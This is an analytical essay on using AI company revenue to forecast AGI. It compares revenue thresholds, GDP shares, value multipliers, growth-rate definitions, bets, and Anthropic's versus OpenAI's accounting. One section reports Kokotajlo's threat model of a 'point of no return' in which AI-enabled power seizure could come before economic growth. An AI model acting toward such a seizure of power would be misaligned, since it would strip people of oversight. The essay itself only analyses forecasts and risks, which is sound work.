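Parity is much more plausible if AI becomes able to do remote jobs within a few years. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips had the combined computing power of about 4 million brains, on Erdil's assumptions. If a fifth of the world's 3.6 billion workers can do their jobs from home, and one brain's worth of chips running around the clock can cover a little over four full-time jobs, then replacing all of those workers would take about 165 million brains' worth of chips, about 40 times the 2024 total. Until companies had built that many,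 AI could sell at close to human wages while doing only part of the work. AI could therefore be able to do every remote job several years before its revenue came near $20 trillion, and during those years its revenue would depend much more on the supply of chips than on total wages.

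## AI revenue as a share of world output

The largest proposed threshold is the world economy itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025, describes a simple way to forecast AGI: extrapolate AI revenue until it makes up most of world GDP. By its estimate, the leading AI companies were then earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031:

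years = ln($100 trillion / $20 billion) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 = 6.0

Kokotajlo called the revenue method a "decent proxy" for when AGI will arrive and used it to estimate a date in the early 2030s, close to the result from the project's far more detailed model. His median dates at the time were 2030 for an Automated Coder and 2031 for a superhuman AI researcher. He trusted the revenue method less than the model but still gave it some weight.

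The threshold of "most of the world economy" is less arbitrary than it sounds, because half of gross world product (about $63 trillion) is close to what the world's workers earn (about $66 trillion). If AI companies charged as much as people do, their revenue would pass that threshold at about the time AI was doing nearly all paid work, which would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and Karnofsky's wage criterion. If they charged less, AI could be doing all that work while revenue was still far below the threshold, so passing it would be much better evidence that AGI has arrived than falling short would be that it hasn't.

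The $20 billion starting figure was probably too low, because You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Using $30 billion brings the date forward by only about three months. Applying the same growth factor to the $131 billion of autumn 2026 gives a date of summer 2031.

Kokotajlo also said in advance that he would treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier AGI, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later AGI. The two companies' combined revenue had already grown about 4.4-fold by the autumn.

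### Is revenue a better guide than benchmarks?

A reader asked Kokotajlo why he trusted revenue less than a model that extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. The reader thought revenue was much harder to game and had a clearer end point, since AGI should earn revenue comparable to GDP. Nobody has a similarly obvious end point for task length. Kokotajlo wondered whether automating coding would require AI that could reliably do month-long tasks or 100-year-long ones.

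Lifland replied that extrapolating revenue was a useful exercise but provided much less evidence than the model. He asked which company's revenue to extrapolate, because OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. He also thought continued exponential revenue growth was a really bad assumption, since startups usually grow more slowly as they get bigger.

A forecaster who accepts this has to predict when growth will slow. Lifland saw two ways to do so, and neither helps the case for forecasting with revenue. One is to think about what AI will be able to do, but then the forecaster might as well predict capabilities directly. The other is to look at earlier startups that grew this fast. None of them grew to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster relying on them would conclude that AGI will never arrive. That conclusion is much too strong, because those companies weren't selling something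 that could in principle do every job.

Lifland also denied that revenue has the clearer end point. He considered task length about as good, or slightly better, and both hugely uncertain. A rough comparison supports him. If the task length corresponding to AGI could be anywhere from one month to 100 years, the range is a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. Task length would cross it in 3.4 years if it doubled every four months, as it had recently been doing. If the AI revenue corresponding to AGI could be anywhere from 1% to 100% of gross world product, the range is a factor of 100, which revenue would take 4.2 years to cross even if it tripled annually.

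Another participant suggested watching how long the rapid growth lasts instead of projecting it to a fixed end point. Most companies grow very fast for a short time after finding a product that sells, and few then keep improving their products dramatically. If AI companies kept more than doubling their revenue each year after reaching around $100 billion, either current models could earn more than people realize or the companies were making real progress toward transformative AI. This seems the most sensible use of the data. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in August 2026, so the test has only begun, though both were still growing by more than 100% a year in the autumn.

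Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Lifland, but he didn't think task length was a far better guide than revenue. He wanted a weighted mix of the two.

### Six more triplings

If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy about six years after August 2026, but You and Bye don't expect this to happen. They argue from the calculation that either growth slows by then or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. They write that if revenue triples again by August 2027, five more years of tripling would remain.

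On You and Bye's trend, AI revenue would start growing by more dollars a year than the world economy normally does well before the sixth year. The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That growth would add roughly $3.9 trillion of output. AI revenue would reach that sum in less than four years. It would rise by $5.7 trillion in the year to August 2030, and by $84 trillion in the last year before it matched the world economy. Customers could pay that much only by cutting other spending, including wages, or by becoming much richer.

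Confidence about next year's growth doesn't justify much confidence about all six years. Someone who gives each tripling an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give six in a row only a 26% chance. After one success, that chance rises to 33%, because only five triplings remain. The right update is probably larger, because the years aren't independent and another year of tripling would also be a reason to expect more.

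Revenue growth may already be slowing. You and Bye note that the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warn that the reported dates and figures are too uncertain to take these doubling times literally.

### The skeptical reading

In May 2026 a skeptic used the same kind of arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, which is 24 times the skeptic's figure of $111 trillion for gross world product. World output would have to grow about 70% a year just to match that revenue in 2032, not 54% as the skeptic wrote. Since nobody expects such growth, the skeptic concluded that the revenue trend must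 break and that extending it is no evidence for AGI.

The skeptic added that extrapolating any business's growth for long enough gives absurd results. Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain, raised its sales from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. The skeptic calculated that the chain would outgrow today's US economy in 30 years, with sales of $36.7 trillion, and the world economy within 40. The chain's growth is not evidence that it is close to developing AGI.

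The sandwich calculation is wrong by a factor of 100. At that growth rate, sales would be about $370 billion after 30 years and would take almost 70 years to match today's gross world product. The general point still holds, but the comparison with AI is weaker because extending a three-year trend for 70 years takes much more faith than extending it for six years.

Six years is a long time to extrapolate such a young trend. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb, inspired by "Lindy's law", that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has at least tripled every year since the start of 2024, so by this rule it would keep doing so until late 2029, when it would be about $3.5 trillion, or 3% of today's gross world product. The skeptic rejected the rule, arguing that no science supports it and that stock prices don't behave that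 way. Even if the rule holds, revenue would go through only about half the triplings needed to match the size of the world economy.

The skeptic wanted a causal explanation of why revenue would keep growing. The other side answered that language models earn more as they become more useful, and that a model useful enough to earn $10 trillion or $100 trillion would have most of what people mean by AGI. A sandwich chain earning that much would also signal enormous changes, but they wouldn't involve AGI. This explains why AI revenue could be informative, but not why models will keep becoming more useful. Evidence for that has to come from research and testing.

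The skeptic also offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on June 1, 2027. If it kept growing at its August-to-October pace, the run rate would be about $94 billion at the end of 2026 and $135 billion on June 1, 2027, so the skeptic would probably win both bets.

The more cautious forecasts have done worse. The skeptic cited a leaked Anthropic projection of about $150 billion for 2029, and Goldman Sachs has since projected $442 billion for the same year. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters extended straight lines on graphs and got $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI at the end of the year. They contrasted this with the common-sense view that Anthropic couldn't get so far ahead with less computing power. Anthropic's $81 billion in October and OpenAI's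 expectation of at least $70 billion by December are close to the extrapolated figures. Extrapolation has therefore worked well over one year, but that is weak evidence of how well it will work over six.

### What the arithmetic permits

AI revenue can't keep tripling for many years while the world economy grows at its usual pace and looks much as it does now. The skeptic agrees with You and Bye on that. The skeptic infers that revenue growth will slow, while Kokotajlo takes seriously the possibility that the economy will change instead. The arithmetic doesn't show which will happen, and You and Bye leave both possibilities open.

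Nobody can prove that AGI is coming by assuming that AI revenue will reach $100 trillion. But a break in the revenue trend wouldn't show that AGI is far away. Growth could slow at $500 billion because customers had all the coding agents they wanted, or at $5 trillion because several companies had built AGI and were competing its price down. These cases would look similar on a revenue chart, so telling them apart would require evidence about what the AI could do.

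Growth has slowed in every earlier fast-growing technology industry, which is a reason to expect the same for AI. This argument weakens as AI revenue rises, because each tripling rules out some of the levels at which growth might have stopped. At $131 billion, revenue has yet to reach most of those levels.

### One percent, 10% and 100%

The table starts from the generative AI industry's revenue of $175 billion in June 2026 and uses today's gross world product of $126 trillion. The third column divides the revenue among the world's 3.6 billion workers, who earn about $18,000 a year on average.

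| Share of gross world product | AI revenue | Revenue per worker | Date if revenue triples annually | Date if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.26 trillion | $350 | spring 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | $3,500 | spring 2030 | summer 2032 |
| 100% | $126 trillion | $35,000 | mid-2032 | end of 2035 |

AI revenue could reach 1% of world output even if AI were little more than a popular tool. At that level, AI would cost $350 a year per worker, and it would pay for itself if it made the average worker 2% more productive. Advertising already earns about this much.

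At 10% of world output, AI revenue would equal almost a fifth of the total pay of the world's workers, including farmers and builders who may hardly use AI. To earn that much, AI would have to do about 19% of the world's work at the full human price, or 38% at half price, unless much of the money came from work that nobody used to pay for. It would meet Karnofsky's wage criterion, which requires AI to do half of all paid work, only if it charged less than about 38% of what people cost. As with Kokotajlo's $10 trillion, reaching this level by 2030 would be much stronger evidence of AGI than reaching it after many years of slow adoption.

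AI revenue equal to 100% of current world output would be $126 trillion. If AI companies replaced every worker and collected the workers' full pay, they would bring in only $66 trillion. The other $60 trillion goes mostly to the owners of businesses, land and buildings, and to governments as taxes. AI companies could hardly collect all of that as well, so revenue of $126 trillion would almost certainly mean that the economy had become much larger, which would be transformative by any definition in use.

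### When the economy grows too

The table measures AI revenue against a fixed gross world product. Using each year's gross world product instead makes little difference if economic growth is normal. The IMF projects gross world product of $158 trillion in 2031, and using that figure as the 100% mark delays the date when AI revenue reaches it by less than three months if revenue triples annually.

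It makes a big difference if AI itself enlarges the economy. Suppose that each dollar of AI revenue comes with *m* dollars of extra output, where *m* is the value multiplier. Then

AI's share = AI revenue / (output without AI + *m* × AI revenue)

Suppose output without AI is $126 trillion and each dollar of AI revenue adds five dollars to world output, a multiplier of 5. Revenue of $12.6 trillion is then 6.7% of the enlarged economy, and revenue of $126 trillion is 16.7%. The share never reaches 20%, however much revenue grows. With any multiplier of 2 or more, AI revenue could never become most of the world economy, so Kokotajlo's threshold would be out of reach because AI had been so beneficial. You and Bye's calculation avoids this problem by fixing the threshold at today's output.

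Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give an example of a share and an economy growing together. They ask how productive AI must become to justify what five American technology companies are spending on data centers and equipment, and they infer a jump in the AI sector's productivity by a factor of about 2.7. Their model then gives a 50% annual chance, over two years, of another jump of the same size. By 2030, AI is between 8% and 39% of the economy, and total output has grown by an additional 5 to 58 percentage points. At the top of those ranges, the AI sector is about 62% as large as the whole economy would have been without the boom, but only 39% of the economy that actually exists. (These shares measure the AI sector's output, which isn't the same as AI companies' sales.)

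### Why 100% is not a ceiling

AI revenue could even exceed gross world product, because revenue includes what firms pay one another for inputs, which GDP leaves out. If a family pays $100 for an AI tutor and the tutoring company pays $60 to the model's developer, AI revenue is $160 while GDP includes only the $100. Total sales across all firms exceed GDP for the same reason.

AI revenue equal to gross world product therefore wouldn't mean AI had produced everything, and growth could continue past that point. The skeptic's $2.7 quadrillion for Anthropic is absurd for a slightly different reason. A company can't add more value than the whole world produces, so with world output at $111 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay at least 96% of its revenue to other firms for inputs.

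## Revenue needed to speed up economic growth

A forecaster can also base the threshold on the economy's growth rate instead of its size. Several researchers define transformative AI as AI that makes output grow at some extraordinary rate. Their definitions don't mention revenue, but a forecaster can use the value multiplier to estimate how much AI companies would have to earn for growth to reach a given rate.

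### Definitions stated as growth rates

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its present pace. Her colleague Davidson (2021) studied "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

These numbers come from taking the comparison with the industrial revolution literally. Davidson cites estimates that world growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30%. The world economy would then double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at the 3.1% the IMF expects for 2026.

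Cotra also gave a version in which the software only has to be able to speed up growth this much if people used it everywhere it was profitable. AI could meet that version years before growth rose, much as it could meet Karnofsky's wage criterion before anyone paid for its work.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes rebounds after a disaster. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

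Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, set a much lower bar in February 2025. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Patel said that Microsoft's AI revenue of $13 billion a year would reach $130 billion in about four years if the trend continued, and asked whether that would require AGI. Nadella dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI milestones and answered, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so 10% is a rough figure.

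Some economists use measures other than total output. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 book of the same name counts AI as transformative only if total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and capital can't explain, grows at three to five times its historical average. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give no number and call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Today a new machine usually needs a worker, and investment can't produce more workers. If investment could supply the labor too, they find, growth would rise dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

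### Greenblatt's $600 billion

In the spring of 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated how much AI companies would be earning when AI had added 20% to US GDP:

1. AI companies would earn about $20 billion in 2025, and their revenue had roughly tripled every year for two and a half years.
2. About half of that, $10 billion, came from the United States.
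3. Each dollar of revenue might add ten dollars of output, because AI companies keep only a small part of the value they create.
4. A fifth of US GDP is about $6 trillion, which at that multiplier takes $600 billion of US revenue.
5. Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion takes ln(60) / ln(3) = 3.7 years of tripling, so the date is early or mid-2029.

If the US share stayed at half, AI companies would be earning $1.2 trillion worldwide.

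Most of the extra output would arrive in the last year, when US AI revenue would rise from $200 billion to $600 billion. Greenblatt put economic growth in that year at about 10%, but his figures give 12.5% before any ordinary growth, because AI would add $4 trillion to an economy it had already raised to $32 trillion.

He thought a multiplier of 3 or 5 was also defensible. The table applies his method to other multipliers, starting from the same $10 billion.

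| Value multiplier | US revenue needed | Worldwide revenue | Date if revenue triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion | early 2029 |
| 5 | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | autumn 2029 |
| 3 | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | early 2030 |
| 1 | $6 trillion | $12 trillion | early 2031 |

Greenblatt didn't much like forecasting from revenue. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially until it passed $600 billion, before 2030. He thought growth could slow if progress stalled, investors lost patience, or the chip industry ran out of factory capacity, which he expected around 2029. Revenue could also beat the trend, for example if AI became useful enough to speed up its own adoption.

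AI revenue has so far beaten the trend. Greenblatt's $1.2 trillion is about 1% of gross world product, and the industry would now reach it in spring 2028 if revenue triples every year. Even if revenue only doubles every year, the industry would reach it by his original date. His multiplier is now more doubtful than his revenue forecast.

### The general link between revenue and growth

Greenblatt's reasoning works for any growth rate:

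AI's contribution to growth = value multiplier × yearly rise in revenue / GDP

If AI revenue rises by $1 trillion in a year and each extra dollar of revenue adds $3 to world output, AI adds $3 trillion to output. With world output at about $120 trillion, that adds 2.5 percentage points to growth that year.

To add 25 percentage points to growth, AI would have to raise output by $30 trillion in one year. With ordinary growth of about 3%, total growth would be 28%, near the top of Cotra's range. Adding 7 points would bring growth to Nadella's 10%. When revenue triples in a year, two-thirds of the final figure is new, so the final figure has to be 1.5 times the required rise. The dates in the table assume that the industry's revenue triples every year from June 2026.

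| Growth added by AI | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | $4.5 trillion (mid-2029) | $1.5 trillion (mid-2028) | $450 billion (spring 2027) |
| 7 points | $12.6 trillion (spring 2030) | $4.2 trillion (spring 2029) | $1.26 trillion (spring 2028) |
| 25 points | $45 trillion (mid-2031) | $15 trillion (mid-2030) | $4.5 trillion (mid-2029) |

On this trend, the choice between Nadella's bar and Cotra's hardly matters, because revenue would go from one to the other in 14 months. The multiplier matters more, since for 25 points it changes the revenue needed by $40 trillion and the date by two years.

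The formula also applies to Patel's question. If Microsoft's AI revenue reached $130 billion on the trend he described, it would rise by about $57 billion in the final year. Even with a multiplier of 10, that increase would add only half a percentage point to world growth, so $130 billion for one company falls far short of Nadella's benchmark.

Growth depends on the yearly rise in revenue, so no fixed level of revenue guarantees fast growth. With a multiplier of 3, an AI industry that earns $15 trillion a year would have added 25 percentage points to growth if its revenue had tripled over the past year, 19 points if it had doubled, and 7.5 points if it had risen by a quarter. If revenue hadn't changed, AI would have added nothing to that year's growth, although the economy would still be $45 trillion larger than without AI.

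Lasting fast growth also takes much more revenue than a single fast year. Eventually, AI revenue can grow only as fast as the economy. If AI then produces nearly all growth, its revenue has to equal the largest share of output the multiplier allows, which is 1 divided by the multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, AI companies would have to earn a third of world output to keep growth at 30%, but only an eighth to reach it for one year. A single year is enough for the definition Erdil and Besiroglu use. But the industrial revolution changed growth for centuries, so even a very large burst might not fit Karnofsky's original definition if it ended after a year or two.

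### What the multiplier depends on

Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a year for AI that does the work of an analyst who earned $100,000. If the analyst finds another job that produces $100,000, output rises by nearly that amount because the old work still gets done, and the multiplier is close to 10. If the new job produces only $30,000, the multiplier is about 3. If the analyst stays unemployed, output hardly changes and the multiplier is about zero, even though the AI company still receives $10,000.

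In this example, a lower price for AI raises the multiplier by as much as it reduces revenue, so the effect on growth depends on how much work AI takes over in a year and what the people it replaces do next. A forecaster who raises the multiplier because AI is cheap should also expect less revenue for the same amount of work.

The $30 trillion needed to add 25 percentage points to growth is 45% of the world's $66 trillion wage bill. If AI added to output only by replacing people, it would have to take over almost half of all paid work in one year, and everyone it replaced would have to find equally productive work almost immediately, which isn't believable. Even adding 7 points would require AI to take over work worth 13% of the wage bill in a year.

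Growth of 30% would therefore have to come mostly from AI workers that add to the human workforce. Davidson explains how this could restart an old feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. If AI could do people's work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems and the loop would resume.

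Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could exceed 30% even without any new ideas. In their simplest model, output depends only on capital and on workers, who may be people or AI systems, and investment can increase the number of AI workers. Growth eventually exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. At that cost, *s* has to be at least 20%, which Western countries have managed in the past. The result assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does and an AI worker as productive as the average American, so it describes what would follow from such AI without showing that anyone can build it.

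The multiplier in that economy would be low. In the model, workers receive 70% of all income, and nearly all of that would eventually pay for AI workers. If AI companies collected that money, they would take in 70 cents of every extra dollar of output, which is a multiplier of about 1.4. Keeping growth at 30% would then require AI revenue equal to 70% of world output, close to Kokotajlo's threshold of most of the world economy. A multiplier of 10 is more plausible for the early years, when cheap AI replaces expensive work, than for the period of explosive growth.

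### The effect on growth so far

So far, AI has raised US output mainly because companies are building data centers, not because customers are using the AI they buy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the buildout. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this spending goes to imports, which add nothing to US output, so the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom that came with it encouraged further spending, and together the two raised GDP by about 0.6%.

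In Furman's model, the gain from the buildout by the end of 2028 is 0.45% of GDP if above-trend spending settles at 1.6% of GDP, and about 0.7% if spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year. Those are totals for more than two years, so the effect on annual growth is smaller.

Other estimates are much larger. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported an earlier calculation by Furman that US growth in early 2025 was an annual rate of 0.1% excluding data centers and information technology. In November 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. But subtracting a category of spending from GDP treats imported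 servers as if they were made in the US. It also assumes that the workers and money would otherwise have sat idle. Furman's simulation accounts for both problems, so it is the better guide, though he stresses that it is only one model.

The value multiplier can't be calculated from these figures, because they measure the cost of building AI, not the benefit of using it. Furman's 0.3% of GDP, or about $98 billion, is 1.1 times half of the industry's $175 billion, but that ratio is not a value multiplier. The benefit of using AI should appear as higher productivity, which Furman left out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

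Other studies have found little effect on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Labor productivity has been growing by about 2.5% a year, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle.

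These findings make a multiplier of 10 hard to believe for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose by about $100 billion between the start of the year and the autumn. If half of that came from the United States, a multiplier of 10 implies that AI raised US output by $500 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, in less than a year. The economy normally grows by about 2% a year, so an effect that large should be easy to see in the data. A multiplier of 3 implies about 0.5% and a multiplier of 1 about 0.15%, and either could easily go unnoticed.

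The multiplier could still rise. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that productivity may improve as workers and firms learn to use it better. A company that buys AI this year and reorganizes around it two years later pays for it well before the gain appears in GDP, and some benefits may never appear there.

### What growth scenarios imply about revenue

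In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios differ in how much cognitive work AI automates. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the GDP for each scenario. GDP starts at about $31 trillion in January 2026 and would reach $33.56 trillion in January 2030 without AI.

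The scenarios don't depend on revenue, but combining them with revenue forecasts gives the multiplier each would need. The industry's revenue will be about $2 trillion in January 2030 if it doubles every year from June 2026, and about $8.6 trillion if it triples every year. The last two columns assume that half of the revenue comes from the United States.

| Scenario | US GDP in January 2030 | Added by AI | Multiplier needed if revenue doubles annually | Multiplier needed if it triples annually |
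|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | $2.8 trillion | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | $10.9 trillion | 11 | 2.5 |

If AI revenue doubles every year and the multiplier is near 3, the result is the substantial scenario, in which the US economy grows by an average of 4% a year. That would be remarkable, but it is far below every growth rate in the definitions of transformative AI. The extreme scenario, in which growth averages more than 9%, requires either a very high multiplier or another three and a half years of revenue tripling annually. If revenue triples for that long but growth is only modest, most of the trillions of dollars that AI companies collect will come from other companies' sales or from workers' wages.

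### A bet against explosive growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect an explosion of AI capabilities but consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline. Even that is fast, they point out, because a country growing 4.7% a year becomes twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as rich.

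Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending much of their money on what AI produces.
- There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research and greatly speed up technological progress.

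The condition about spending matters most for revenue. If AI makes legal advice and software almost free, people may spend the savings on things AI can't supply, such as land or the company of other people. AI would then become a small part of what people buy, as food did, and its revenue and contribution to growth would level off. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that objections based on a preference for human-made goods may not take seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace people in most tasks. This disagreement is partly about timing. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and agree that standard theory allows explosive growth.

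Moll has also bet against explosive growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. At those odds, the bet is fair if MacAskill's side has a 20% chance of winning.

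The formula relates the bet to revenue. Growth of 15% is about 13 points above normal, or $4.2 trillion of extra US output in a year. With a multiplier of 3 and half of all revenue coming from the United States, the AI industry could produce that much extra output if its worldwide revenue reached $5.7 trillion after doubling in the past year. Revenue would reach that level by mid-2031 if it doubled annually from June 2026. With a multiplier of 1, the industry would need $17 trillion, which it would reach in 2033, just in time for the bet. So Moll's side is betting that revenue will grow much more slowly than doubling each year, or that much of it won't represent extra output. Both seem quite possible, but MacAskill's side should look attractive to anyone who expects even a slower version of the recent trend to continue.

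### Could the decisive events come before growth?

Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth as a yardstick years before the AI Futures Project added revenue to its model. He argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that would bring this about may differ from those that speed up growth, and may take effect after a different delay, so there is no particular reason for the point of no return to coincide with faster growth.

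Kokotajlo gave several examples of how the point of no return might come earlier. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but could be well worth the price to a political faction. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. Speeding up the world economy takes years, because it means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo didn't claim any of this was certain, and he accepted that the point of no return might also come years after growth took off.

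He also noted that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but gross world product still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Someone waiting for faster growth as the sign of a transformed world would have missed the conquests that decided who benefited.

One reply disputed the history on the grounds that growth in the leading countries was speeding up well before 1700, which the world average did not show. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast for the period, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. At modern speeds, a similar acceleration might mean US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the most dramatic events during the second doubling. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had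 thought, and that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output. He still thought the decisive events could come early in the acceleration.

His later forecasts are consistent with that view. They imply that the leading company will earn roughly $500 billion to $800 billion a year when it builds an Automated Coder. If the industry is still about 2.4 times as large as its leader, the industry will earn $1.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion. With revenue tripling and a multiplier of 3, AI would then add two or three percentage points to world growth. AI could therefore be writing all of a company's software while the world economy grew by 5% or 6%, well short of even Nadella's benchmark.

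Revenue would give earlier warning than GDP growth in this case, because AI sales would have multiplied long before they were large enough to noticeably affect GDP. Kokotajlo agreed in the earlier discussion that the share prices of AI companies were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. But revenue wouldn't give warning of AI that a government or company keeps to itself.

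### What GDP counts

Anton Korinek raised a different problem in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, when he asked, "growth in what?" GDP measures final goods, meaning what people consume plus investment in lasting equipment. A data center counts as investment, but an AI system's daily electricity and maintenance count as inputs rather than final goods. An economy of AI systems could therefore grow enormously while GDP, which is built around human consumption, stayed fairly flat. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios.

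He illustrated it with two islands that trade with each other. People live on one and sell oil to the AIs on the other, whose technology doubles every year. In return, the people get excellent AI services, but those are only a small part of what they buy. Their own energy keeps getting more expensive as the AIs use more of it. Human GDP rises modestly while the AIs' output nearly doubles each year. If competition for energy became severe enough, human GDP could fall.

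Erdil and Besiroglu partly address the measurement problem by defining explosive growth as what statistical agencies would report under good conditions, with new products properly counted. That helps when the statistics are slow to include a product, but it doesn't answer Korinek's objection, because the agencies could measure perfectly and still leave out everything AIs consume. A better answer to him is that an AI economy can't expand for long without more chips, power stations and data centers, which GDP counts as investment. In Trammell and Korinek's own models, growth is rapid when machines can build more machines. Korinek's scenario therefore seems most likely if AI systems improve mainly through better software, or if energy becomes so scarce that new data centers leave much less of it for people.

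In Korinek's scenario, revenue could also rise by trillions of dollars with little effect on GDP if AI companies sold mostly to one another, because the value multiplier would be close to zero. The transformation would then meet a revenue threshold but no definition based on growth rates.

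## Counting revenue, profit or value added

Every date in the previous sections starts from a revenue figure, and Anthropic and OpenAI calculate theirs differently. The difference was hard to examine until Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. Amendments on November 2 and 10 added third-quarter results and an October run rate. OpenAI will probably file in 2027, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026), so its figures still come mostly from leaks and executives' remarks.

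The filing indicates that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, value added of at most about $7 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion.

### One sale, two revenues

Customers can buy AI models from the developer or through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, which handles the sale and takes a cut. If a customer pays $100 through a platform that keeps $20, Anthropic would count $100 as revenue because it books such sales gross, while OpenAI would count $80 because it books them net.

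| | Gross (Anthropic) | Net (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of the platform's cut | $20 | – |
| Left for everything else | $80 | $80 |

The two companies keep the same amount of money, but Anthropic reports 25% more revenue. If the platform kept $80 instead of the illustrative $20, Anthropic would still report $100 and OpenAI would report $20. Both methods can be correct under US accounting rules, where the choice depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it.

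*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing confirms it books cloud-marketplace sales gross. It then records the platforms' share as a selling cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of the three, so outsiders can't convert its revenue to OpenAI's method exactly.

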